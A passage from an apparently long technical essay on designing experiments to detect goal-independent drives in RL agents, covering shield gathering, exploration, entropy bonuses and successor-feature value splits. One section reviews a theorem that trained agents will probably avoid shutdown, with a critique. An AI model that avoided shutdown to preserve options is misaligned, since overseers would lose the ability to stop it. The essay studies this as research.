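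The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards. Each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't run away for long.

Shah and colleagues trained three groups of agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps respectively, and tested all of them for 200 steps. Each group began with ten random seeds and trained for at least 3 billion steps. The researchers discarded the best and worst seeds in each group and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

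The agents trained for 25 steps at a time, which over-collected shields, shifted somewhat towards apples when the monsters were gone, but Shah and colleagues note that the switch was incomplete. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time switched almost completely, and their results were nearly identical to those of agents trained for 200.

This experiment is a much better comparison than Keys and Chests because the three groups differ only in the length of their training episodes. The first group had little practice at living without monsters, while the agents trained on 100-step episodes had plenty. Training in different situations helped, but giving the first group more of the same training probably would not have, since Shah and colleagues report that performance had converged.

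The remaining gathering could still be insurance against the monsters returning. An agent that has seldom seen a grid without monsters has had little chance to learn that they don't come back, so keeping some shields may be reasonable. The experimenter could test this by starting the agent with no monsters and ten shields, the most it can carry. Another shield would then be useless even if all five monsters returned, so if the agent still went after shields, insurance would not explain it.

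Dropping the best and worst seeds makes the averages steadier, but the extreme agents are among the most interesting in a study of drives.

The experiment also doesn't show how common such habits are. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a blog post about the paper, says that the researchers wanted this mechanism from the beginning and had to adjust the environment quite a bit to get clean results. At first the agent learned to run from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In another version it wandered around without much planning. The post suggests this may have been because apples and shields were so dense that planning brought little benefit. Such adjustments are legitimate when the aim is to show that something can happen, but they mean that the result can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in an environment that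 nobody had tuned for it.

### Why neither experiment settles the question

In both experiments, each agent learned from a single reward function and received no goal as input, so the experimenters could change the situation but not the goal. An agent that collects shields in an empty grid may value shields whatever its goal, or it may have learned a crude strategy for collecting apples safely. The experimenters could distinguish these explanations only by testing the agent with other goals. If it had also learned to carry mushrooms to a basket or stand on a flag, they could see whether it still went for shields under those goals when there were no monsters.

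In both experiments, the agents that over-gathered had also had very little practice at gathering only when needed. Keys were always scarce in one, and monsters were nearly always near in the other. The results confirm that an agent can keep gathering when its training hardly ever included a situation where it should stop. Ngo's prediction and shared competence are both consistent with this, but they lead to different predictions about an agent that has had to stop gathering under many goals and then receives a new one.

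An experimenter could extend Monster Gridworld to test this by training agents on several goals, with monsters throughout most episodes and monster-free episodes for only half of the goals. The critical test would put the agents in a monster-free grid under a goal from the other half, and then under a held-out goal. If the agents ignored shields in both cases, they would have learned something general about when shields are useful. If they ignored shields only under the goals they had practised without monsters, they would look more like agents with a drive and a few exceptions. A control group with no monster-free episodes would show how much shield gathering to expect without that practice.

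### How long should test episodes last?

In most of the maze tests above, a drive can do only limited damage because there is one useless key, fetching it takes a few steps, and the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. Losses can be far larger in worlds like the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, where the agent can stay at the means but can reach the goal only occasionally. Their mathematics also gives a rule for how long a test should be.

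The agent leaves the common state with probability ε at each step, so it waits 1/ε steps on average. One step in the instrumental state (reward −1) and one in the terminal state (reward M) complete the round trip, so the best possible average reward per step is

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

Now suppose an agent behaves as if each step in the instrumental state were worth w instead of −1, and values everything else correctly. If it stays there, it gets w per step by its own reckoning. If it keeps making round trips, it gets w + M every 1/ε + 2 steps. Staying is therefore better by its own reckoning when

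w > M / (1/ε + 1)

This is the threshold Marklund and colleagues derive, written in terms of the average wait. In their illustration, w is M/20, which traps the agent if the average wait is longer than 19 steps, however large M is. With a shorter wait, the agent would behave perfectly despite the same confusion.

A small drive may thus go unnoticed if the goal comes around quickly. To detect a drive of size w, the experimenter needs a wait of more than M/w − 1 steps. The episode must also last several round trips, because the waits are random and even an ideal agent may reach the goal late. The table below doubles the minimum wait to leave a margin and allows for ten round trips.

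| Value of the means per step, as a share of the goal | Minimum wait | Wait in the test | Length of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 steps | 38 steps | 400 steps |
| 1% | 99 steps | 198 steps | 2,000 steps |
| 0.1% | 999 steps | 1,998 steps | 20,000 steps |

In the top row, if the goal is worth 100, an ideal agent earns about 2.5 points per step, or roughly 990 over 400 steps. An agent that values the means at 5 loses 1 point for every step it stays there, so it could finish several hundred points below zero. A 20-step episode would often not show this difference, because even the ideal agent would usually still be waiting for its first chance to reach the goal.

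Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of this result for reward functions that mix true reward with value in every state, instead of getting one state wrong. If the degree of confusion β is at least 0.1, the agent is trapped when the average wait is more than 30 steps and the goal is worth more than 900. These thresholds come from the conditions used in the proof, so lower ones may also be enough.

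The calculation assumes that the agent gets value from the means at every step, but an agent picks up a key only once. To apply it to the maze, the experimenter would need keys that reappear. If a new key appears every ten steps and the agent values each one at v, then w is roughly v/10. The tile would also have to reappear, after a long enough wait, and the episode would have to continue when the agent reached it.

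The agent in their example also values later reward as much as immediate reward. Most trained agents discount later reward, which changes the threshold. Suppose reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent is one step away from it. Moving on brings M at the next step, while staying forever is worth w/(1 − γ), counted from the same step. An agent that expects no time limit will therefore stay if w is greater than (1 − γ)M. This threshold is a thousandth of M when γ is 0.999, as in Keys and Chests, and a tenth of M when γ is 0.9.

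An agent may linger in a long test for reasons other than treating a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in the video game Private Eye that moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping and missing. Its reward function was learned from human feedback. They infer that this function rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they regard as a separate fault. In the maze, an agent that circles near the keys might be trying to reach the tile and failing. Running the same long episode without any keys would show whether it can reach the tile repeatedly.

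Agents trained on short episodes might also behave oddly in long ones simply because the length is unfamiliar. The Monster Gridworld results are somewhat reassuring, because the agents trained on 100 steps coped well with 200. In the same experiment, a short test would have missed the habit of collecting shields, which became visible only after the first 25 steps. Until then, monsters were nearly always around and collecting shields was the right thing to do.

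## Testing for exploration and for keeping options open

An experimenter can tell whether a key is useless by comparing routes. Exploring and keeping options open are harder to judge, because their value depends on what the agent knows and what may happen later. An agent that looks into a side room may be checking for a shortcut, and one that avoids a door that locks behind it may be allowing for a change of goal. Exploring is sensible unless the agent knows there is nothing useful to find, and keeping options open is sensible unless it knows its goal won't change. The experimenter therefore has to rule out these possibilities and make sure the agent knows they are ruled out.

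*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple gamble to show when exploring helps. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the right-hand lever is the rewarding one with probability 0.75. An agent with a single pull should always choose the right-hand lever. If it gets two pulls, keeps the better result and has to use the same fixed probabilities for both, its best policy is to choose the right-hand lever only 75% of the time, which raises its chance of winning from 75% to about 81%. If it knows which lever gives the reward, it should always pull that one, however many tries it gets. So exploration helps only if the agent is uncertain and will get another try, and a test can remove either condition.

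### Exploration without a bonus

Engineers often add a bonus for novelty to the reward. An agent trained this way may explore because the bonus rewarded exploring, so agents that explore without a bonus are more informative. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions for exploration without a bonus. The environment must have recurring structure, so that what the agent learns early stays useful. The agent must have memory that lasts from one episode to the next. Training must use long-horizon credit assignment, which credits an action for rewards that come much later.

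Rentschler and Roberts used two tasks. In one, the agent chooses among three arms, each of which gives a reward with its own fixed probability. The other is Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal after t steps gives a reward of 1/t. The arms or the grid stay the same for a block of episodes, and after each episode a new block begins with probability 1/n, so a block lasts n episodes on average. The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. They then weakened one condition at a time. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the score of an agent given the best choice in advance.

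| Condition | Three arms | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens, credit across episodes | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No credit across episodes | No appreciable drop | 0.41 |

With the three arms, the score fell to the level of random play only when memory shrank to 32 tokens. Surprisingly, the agents in the bottom row still explored the three arms about as well as before, even though training gave them no credit for anything that happened after the current episode.

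Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network was doing something like Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest value. The agent therefore sometimes tries options it is unsure about. A transformer's value estimates may vary with the details of its record in a way that resembles these draws. Rentschler and Roberts have no theoretical proof of this. Credit across episodes did clearly help in Frozen Lake, where values are harder to estimate.

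If this explanation is right, exploration with the three arms was a by-product of uncertain estimates, neither an end nor a means that training had reinforced for its later benefits. The agents' choices also became more predictable as their records grew, which fits this explanation and counts against a drive to explore regardless of what they knew.

The scores can't rule out such a drive. Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration mainly by total reward, and they conclude that it vanishes without recurring structure. But when the arms change after every episode, exploring can't raise the score. Standard Thompson sampling, which does explore, scored −0.07 here. An agent that kept exploring uselessly would have looked the same as one that had stopped, so a test for a residual drive has to count exploratory actions.

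### Exploration that stops on success

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that explores without receiving any reward. The agent uses single-goal contrastive learning, in which it always pursues the same difficult goal. A network represents each state s as a list of numbers ψ(s), and each action a in state s as a list φ(s, a). Training makes the representation of an action similar to those of the states that followed it and dissimilar to those of unrelated states. The agent then favours the action whose representation is most similar to that of the goal g.

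Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this amounts to maximising an implicit reward, if each action's representation matches the average representation of the states that follow it. The quantity the agent maximises is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g) ]

The more closely a state's representation in the network resembles the goal's, the more that state therefore attracts the agent. At the start, nearly every state's representation resembles the goal's. As the agent visits states and doesn't find the goal, training makes their representations less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on to states it hasn't tried. Once it finds the goal, training makes the representations of states along the successful path more similar to the goal's, and the agent keeps returning by that path.

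They observed this reversal in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves discs between three positions. Before the agent reached the goal, it most often visited the states least similar to the goal. Afterwards, it most often visited the states most similar to it. When they gave an agent in a maze of four rooms a goal that didn't exist, it explored the whole maze. Eventually every state was equally unlike the goal, and the agent wandered at random.

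They also changed the network's representations directly, so that a patch of one room looked like the goal to the network. The agent then often made a detour through the patch, even in episodes where it reached the real goal. It was responding to a false resemblance to its goal, though the detours could be mistaken for a drive to visit the patch.

If an agent stops exploring once it finds the goal, that is evidence that exploring was only a means to reach it. An agent that values exploring for its own sake would have as much reason to explore afterwards as before, because the unvisited rooms are still just as novel. The learned curiosity in Empty Rooms also stopped once the agent found the goal.

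Bastankhah and colleagues added a random number that changed at every step in one of the four rooms. An agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as the contrastive agent, and kept doing so after it had found the goal. This agent would make a good positive control, one that any test for useless exploration ought to detect.

The contrastive agent is less suitable for a test with frozen weights than Rentschler and Roberts's agent, which can use its memory to switch from exploring to returning. The contrastive agent makes this switch only as training changes its representations. It is also unclear how well the contrastive mechanism works with many goals. When Bastankhah and colleagues collected data under random goals, visited places didn't become reliably dissimilar to the target, and the agent often got stuck in small regions. However,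 one version reached two goals when they combined the goals' representations.

Nor is exploring after success always a sign of a drive, because there may be a shorter route. Suppose an agent in Frozen Lake knows a 10-step route, which earns 0.1 per episode, and sees a 30% chance that a 6-step route exists, which would earn about 0.167. Searching for one episode would settle the matter but forfeit that episode's 0.1. Without discounting, the average gain from searching depends on how many episodes remain:

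- In blocks that average 30 episodes, the agent can expect 29 more, so searching gains about 0.58 and is well worth the cost.
- In blocks that average 3 episodes, it can expect 2 more, so searching gains only 0.04.
- In an episode that the agent knows to be the last, searching gains nothing.

### Offering the agent useless information

The best time to test for a drive to explore is therefore the last episode of a block, and the agent has to know it is the last. The blue tile is in plain view, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. The agent must still have something unknown to explore, so the experimenter can add a closed room off the route, with contents that can't affect the goal.

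The agent might still go into the room for novelty rather than information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example that separates the two. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes, inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display blank from then on. Playing keeps the display active, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes, so it learns strictly more by inspecting.

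Viteri and colleagues prove that several common exploration rewards nevertheless favour playing. These include rewards for surprising observations, empowerment (a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later), and a bonus for rarely seen observations when the agent adds it up over 64 steps or more. An agent trained on any of these could look curious while passing up the only thing there is to learn.

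The maze test should therefore offer several side trips, one at a time, each adding four steps. The table shows which side trips each kind of agent should take.

| Side trip | Drive for information | Attraction to random change | Attraction to control | Shared competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed room with unknown, unchanging contents | Yes | No | No | No |
| Screen showing random digits by a known rule | No | Yes | No | No |
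| Buttons that change a lamp in a known way | No | No | Yes | No |
| Empty room that the agent has already seen | No | No | No | No |

An agent would show evidence of a drive for information if, under many held-out goals, it entered the closed room much more often than the empty one and mostly ignored the screen and the buttons. The experimenter could then lengthen the side trip to find how long it must be before the agent stops exploring.

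The result counts only if the agent can detect when it has nothing to gain from exploring. Training should therefore include episodes marked as the last in their block, and the experimenter should check that the agent uses the mark. In a maze with a possible shortcut, the agent should search for it when many episodes remain and take the known route in the last episode. The experimenter should also hide the blue tile in one of several closed rooms, to check that the agent explores when its goal requires it.

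### Goals that training leaves open

The best-known prediction about trained agents keeping options open concerns shutdown, which removes every option at once. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) begins with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For Langosco and colleagues' coin game, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end.

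They then place the agent in a new state. One action shuts it down for good, and the others lead to states that it never visited in training. Their proof, which builds on Turner and Tadepalli's work, goes as follows:

1. Take any goal in the set for which shutting down is best. It must give the shutdown state a high reward.
2. Swap that reward with the reward of another reachable state, one to which the agent can keep returning.
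3. The new goal is also in the set, because training never visited either state.
4. Under the new goal, shutting down is no longer best, because the agent can collect the high reward many times by staying active.

If there are n states the agent can keep returning to, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, and no two swaps produce the same goal. An agent equally likely to have learned any goal in the set will therefore avoid shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% when there are nine such states.

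A state counts towards n only if the agent cares enough about the future that its expected visits to the state, each discounted by how late it comes, add up to more than one. Suppose a room is ten steps away and the agent can return to it every ten steps. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the visits add up to about 0.6, so the room doesn't count. If γ is 0.99, they add up to about 9.6, which is above the threshold.

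Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent has learned a goal and that training picked this goal at random from the compatible set. They assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. The assumption implies that nothing an agent learned in training affects what it values in new states. In his example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something general about theft. Under the assumption, a goal that favours stealing the snake is just as likely as one that favours walking away.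 Thorstad accepts that agents may get too little practice with shutdown requests in training, but points out that this is a separate argument that the theorem doesn't support.

Even if its assumptions held, the theorem would not predict a residual drive. Each agent in the proof avoids shutdown because it can reach its goal only by staying active, and it may place no value on options as such. The theorem also doesn't cover a test that gives the agent a held-out goal in a maze made of familiar parts, because the agent can reach states it knows.

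The training-compatible set is still useful for designing such a test. Suppose an agent acts as if it were worth taking up to w extra steps to finish by a route that keeps its options open, whatever its goal. If in training it never had to choose between a short route that closed off options and a longer one that didn't, every positive w is compatible with its training. If it often faced that choice, with the longer route taking two more steps, and always took the short one, w can't be much more than 2. The experimenter can therefore calculate before testing how strong a preference for keeping options open could remain after training.

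### Giving up options to succeed

Staying active often helps an agent reach its goal. Thorstad describes a gridworld from Cullen and colleagues in which an agent can press a button to extend its episode. In his example, the button gives the agent five steps instead of two, enough time to collect a second coin. Pressing it is therefore not evidence of a drive to keep going. A test for such a drive has to make the agent's options worthless, so that it does best by giving them up.

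Suppose the agent stands in a hall and has to reach a blue tile. A door leads there in four steps but locks behind the agent. A gallery takes eight steps but keeps every other room within reach. The agent earns 20 points for reaching the current goal and loses 1 for each step. A lamp shows the probability q that the goal will change, on the third step, to a red tile in another room. If it does, an agent that took the door can't reach the red tile, and its episode ends after four steps. An agent in the gallery can turn back and reach the red tile in a total of 12 steps.

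The quick door's average payoff is 16(1 − q) − 4q = 16 − 20q, and the gallery's is 12(1 − q) + 8q = 12 − 4q.

| Chance that the goal changes | Quick door | Gallery | Value of w at which the agent switches to the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | The gallery is already better |

In the top row, the agent must lock itself in to get the best payoff. If it takes the gallery anyway, it behaves as if open options were worth more than 4 steps. An agent that values them at 3 steps would take the quick door when q is 0 but the gallery when q is 0.1, so a weak drive would show up as too much caution. But an agent that misjudges small probabilities would make the same choice. A safer test keeps q at 0 and shortens the gallery to six steps, which would reveal any w above 2.

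The bottom row is a check for competence. An agent that takes the gallery when q is 0.5 and the quick door when q is 0 understands the lamp and keeps its options open only when doing so is useful. Training has to include episodes with q at 0, or the agent may never learn that its goal can be certain. The experimenter should then test the agent with goals for which it had no training episodes with q at 0.

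An agent may also take the gallery because it wanders or avoids the quick door because of its appearance. To measure how often this happens, the experimenter can add a lock to the gallery's entrance, so that both routes close off the same options and differ only in length. The rate at which the agent still takes the gallery is the baseline to subtract from its rate without the added lock.

### Entropy bonuses and discounting

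The training algorithm can produce both behaviours by itself. Many algorithms reward an agent for varying its actions, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. They measure variety by entropy, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same action in a state and about 1.39 if it picks evenly among four. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

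Here H is the entropy of the agent's choice in a state and α sets the size of the bonus. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an agent trained on this sum varies its actions and also heads for states where it can combine high entropy with high return.

Even a small bonus can outweigh the goal. Suppose reaching the tile earns 1 and ends the episode, α is 0.01, and there is no step cost or time limit. An agent that chooses evenly among four moves forever earns a bonus of 0.0139 per step. If γ is 0.99, this adds up to about 1.39, more than the tile is worth. If γ is 0.9, it adds up to only 0.14. So an agent with the higher γ might keep wandering near the tile, and an observer could easily mistake this for curiosity or a reluctance to give up options.

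*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the entropy bonus leads an agent to choose the worse of two states. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. From the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. From the bad state, every action gives −1. The agent should choose the good state and then act precisely. But with α at 1, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad one about −0.3, because the agent can vary its actions in the bad state without lowering its reward. Soft actor-critic, a popular maximum-entropy method, settled on the bad state. PPO, a standard method that doesn't count entropy as part of a state's value, chose the good one. Zhang and colleagues describe soft actor-critic's behavior after learning has converged, so more training would not have helped.

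An agent that keeps useless options open because of such a bonus has a residual drive by the behavioural definition. But engineers put that drive into its objective, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show that training on many goals turned a means into an end.

The main control comes from *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022), which separates two uses of entropy in soft actor-critic. Entropy can encourage varied actions when the algorithm updates the policy, and it can count as reward when the algorithm estimates values. Agents that used it only for the policy update generally performed as well or better, so an experimenter can leave it out of the value estimates with little loss in performance. To see how much the entropy reward matters, the experimenter could also train a group with entropy in the value estimates on tasks where the goal never changes. If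 those agents also prefer the gallery, the preference doesn't depend on options ever having been useful.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests another check. An entropy bonus rewards varied actions even if they all lead to the same state. The experimenter could build a room with many duplicate exits to a single corridor. An agent that seeks action entropy might prefer this room, while an agent that values options leading to different states should not.

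Novelty bonuses need similar care because, in noisy environments, some of them don't fade as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy. The experimenter can reduce the bonus to zero and continue training for a while before the test. But the training objective can also produce exploration without a bonus. Nishimori and colleagues' training method scores a policy by the best of several tries, and their agents explored without a bonus in Craftax and a set of small arcade games. When rewards are known, the best policy under this method is still to stop exploring, but training approaches that policy more slowly when the number of tries is larger. Testing the agent at several points late in training would show whether its exploration is still fading.

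Discounting matters here, as it does for keys. If discounting is the only penalty for delay, the gallery's four extra steps reduce an agent's reward by 34% when γ is 0.9 but by only 0.4% when γ is 0.999. An agent with the higher γ may therefore take the gallery just because it loses so little reward.

The options test also needs a positive control. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents whose only objective is to keep their future actions and states varied. They treat food as a means to that end, eating because starving would cut off their options, and they eat more often when they can store less food. An agent trained this way should avoid the quick door even when q is 0. If the test fails to detect this preference, it would probably miss a weaker one too.

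## Looking for a goal-independent part in the agent's value estimates

Behavioural tests can show that an agent makes detours to fetch useless keys under many goals, but not whether those detours share an internal cause. Many agents contain a network that estimates the value of each action, and an experimenter can read its outputs directly. If the network overestimates the value of fetching the key by a similar amount under every goal, a shared cause becomes much more plausible.

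### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate what an agent will experience from how much its goal makes the experience worth. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of features, which are numbers describing what happened on the step, such as whether the agent reached the blue tile. The list w gives the weight of each feature under the current goal. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Changing the goal changes only w, much as hunger or thirst changes how much an animal values food and water. The assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because the reward itself can be one of the features.

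Now suppose that the agent follows a fixed policy π. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum of future rewards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The list ψ contains the successor features. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action a and then follows π. The entries don't depend on the goal, and the agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning by treating each feature as a reward.

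For example, let the features be reaching the blue tile, reaching the red tile and taking a step. Reaching the goal tile gives a reward of 20, each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting.

| Policy | Successor features (blue, red, steps) | Value if the goal is blue | Value if the goal is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the blue tile | (1, 0, 5) | 15 | −5 |
| Fetch the key, then go to the red tile | (0, 1, 12) | −12 | 8 |

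An agent that has stored both lists can evaluate both policies under a new goal without further training. Barreto and colleagues call the next step generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the best stored policy. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ is 0.99.

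The guarantee doesn't make the resulting policy optimal. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who knows where to find the best coffee and the best food in a new city. Some other places serve both, but finding them takes a little research. One of the traveller's two stored policies goes straight to the coffee, and the other goes straight to the food. Research looks like wasted effort because neither policy would use what it reveals, so the traveller never does any.

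The same limitation could make an agent fetch useless keys without overrating them. Suppose all its stored policies fetch the key first, the key is one step behind the agent, and the blue tile is five steps ahead in the open. Stepping back and then following a stored policy takes 7 steps in total. Stepping forward first takes 9, because the stored policy would then turn round to fetch the key. Both estimates are correct, and the agent steps back. It would do so however far away the key was, whereas an agent that places a limited value on keys would ignore a key that was too far away.

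### One value function for all goals

Most goal-conditioned agents use a single value network for all goals, called a universal value function approximator, instead of storing a list of policies. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) compared two designs. One feeds the state and the goal into the network together. The other converts the state and the goal separately into short lists of numbers, then combines the lists with a dot product.

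To train the second design, they arranged the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then looked for a few factors that would reproduce it. In a maze of four rooms, the first of three factors seemed to separate interior squares from corner squares, while the other two encoded which room a square was in. The first factor is a good example of a general pattern with an innocent explanation. Interior squares are close to many goals, so an accurate network should tend to assign them high values whichever goal it receives.

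These networks can also handle goals they were not trained on. Schaul and colleagues trained one on goals in three of the rooms, and it produced usable values for goals in the fourth. Borsa and colleagues used goals that differed more in kind, with agents that collected objects in a three-dimensional room. They trained on only four goals, each of which rewarded one type of object and ignored the other three. Some of the test goals penalised a type of object, which no training goal had done. All the networks did fairly well on the test goals, but those with successor features did considerably better than ordinary universal value networks.

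This is some evidence against the idea that a network trained only on positive goals cannot leave things alone. But the objects in that room were the goals themselves, and each type was worthless under three of the four training goals, so each type's useful share was only 0.25, far below that of a key that helps with nearly every goal.

### Splitting the goal into a mean and a deviation

Let w̄ be the average of the training goals' weights. For a fixed policy, the value then splits into two parts:

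ψ · w = ψ · w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

The first part is the policy's value under the average training goal. The second part corrects for the actual goal. In the example above, the average of the two goals gives a reward of 10 for reaching either tile. Fetching the key and going to the red tile is worth −2 under that average goal. If the actual goal is the red tile, the second part adds 10, which gives the correct value of 8.

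Even correct values have an average across goals, so the first part shouldn't be called the agent's drive just because it doesn't change with the goal. If fetching the key gains 4 steps under one goal, 3 under another and 2 under a third, the average gain is 3 for an agent that is right about all of them. A positive mean only confirms that the key is a convergent means for these goals. The mean becomes a problem if it is too high, or if the deviation doesn't cancel it under a goal for which the key is useless.

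The split is also less simple for a goal-conditioned agent, because its policy changes with the goal. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that value is a linear function of reward only while the policy stays fixed. When the agent adapts its policy to each goal, ψ changes too, so ψ · w̄ is no longer the same for every goal. The experimenter can instead split the value estimates themselves into a mean term, which is the average of Q(s, a, g) over the training goals, and a deviation, which is Q(s, a, g) for a particular goal minus that average.

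### Why the average goal can hide the value of the key

Averaging the values over goals and finding the value of the average goal give different results. The optimal value of a state is the best that any policy can achieve from it:

V*(s, w) = max over π of ψ^π(s) · w

For each policy, the value is a straight-line function of w. The optimal value follows whichever line is highest, so its graph bends upwards where the best policy changes. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) describes the same shape for the best value over a set of policies, as piecewise linear and convex. For any convex function,

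average of V*(s, w) ≥ V*(s, w̄)

Under the average goal, the agent has to choose a single policy. If it knows which goal it has, it can still use that policy, but it can often do better with one suited to that goal.

The hall with three rooms shows the difference. With all three goals equally likely, the agent's POWER was 1 with the key and 0.933 without it. The average of the three goals gives a third of the full reward in every room. An agent with that goal can get the most reward possible by walking into room A, which is open, so its optimal value, rescaled in the same way, is 1/3 with or without the key. The key therefore adds no value under the average goal, although it helps under two of the three real goals.

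POWER uses the average of the optimal values, so it counts the benefit of adapting to each goal. Turner and colleagues write the optimal value in the same form as above, with a policy's discounted visits to each state in place of ψ. An experimenter who wants to know how much of a trained agent's estimate reflects real convergent usefulness should therefore compare its mean term with the average of the optimal values, not with the optimal value of the average goal. (The inequality applies to the value of a state. The advantage of one action over another is a difference between two such values, so its average can be higher or lower than its value under the average goal.)

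The geometry also helps with choosing test goals. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) treats every achievable list of feature totals as a point and takes the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Only the corners of that shape can affect the optimal value. Testing at most one goal per corner is therefore enough to check whether removing some of the first actions, such as stepping towards the key, would ever lower the optimal value. Some environments require a test for every corner, so a few goals chosen for convenience could miss the one for which the key matters.

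### How poor generalisation can look like a drive

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the advantage of gathering is the number of steps saved by fetching the key instead of leaving it. The advantage is +4, +3 and +2 under three training goals, so the mean is +3. Under a held-out goal, fetching the key wastes one step, so the true advantage is −1 and the deviation from the mean is −4.

Suppose that the network has learned the training goals perfectly but responds only partly to an unfamiliar goal. It shrinks the deviation to a fraction α of its true size, and so predicts an advantage of

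3 − 4α

If α is 1, the prediction is −1 and the agent correctly leaves the key. If α is 0.5, the prediction is +1 and the agent fetches it. The agent wrongly fetches the key whenever α is below 0.75, even though no part of the network is devoted to wanting keys.

Such an agent even has a price of gathering. If the mean advantage is m and the key costs c steps under the held-out goal, the network predicts m − α(m + c). The agent fetches the key as long as

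c < m(1 − α)/α

With m at 3, the limit is 1 step when α is 0.75, 3 steps when α is 0.5 and 9 steps when α is 0.25. A limit of 3 steps is also what an observer would expect from an agent that adds a bonus of 3 for every key.

Some evidence suggests that networks shrink their responses in roughly this way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets with several kinds of unfamiliar input. The less an input resembled the training data, the closer the network's prediction usually came to the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would minimise the training error if the network couldn't see the input. For networks trained on squared error, as value networks usually are, that answer is the average of the training targets.

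Kang and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's built-in constants, which were close to the best single guess for all inputs. They used this to make networks cautious. If abstaining earns the best average reward in training, a network given an unfamiliar input tends to abstain. In the maze, an agent might likewise fall back on fetching the key if that was its best option on average.

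The analogy is imperfect. Their networks learned from labelled examples rather than from values that change as an agent learns, and the pattern failed for some inputs, such as adversarial ones. More importantly, a value network that output the same constant for every input would give all actions the same value, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the key. The illustration works only if the network's outputs still depend on the maze but no longer depend on the goal. This seems plausible when the maze is made of familiar parts and only the goal is new, but nobody seems to have tested it.

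### Testing a trained agent

Shrinkage and a constant bonus can give the same result under one held-out goal, but they give different results across several. The table compares an agent that shrinks deviations by half with one that adds 2 to the true advantage of every key. The mean over the training goals is again 3.

| True advantage under a held-out goal | Estimate with α = 0.5 | Estimate with a bonus of 2 |
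|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | +3 | +5 |
| +7 | +5 | +9 |

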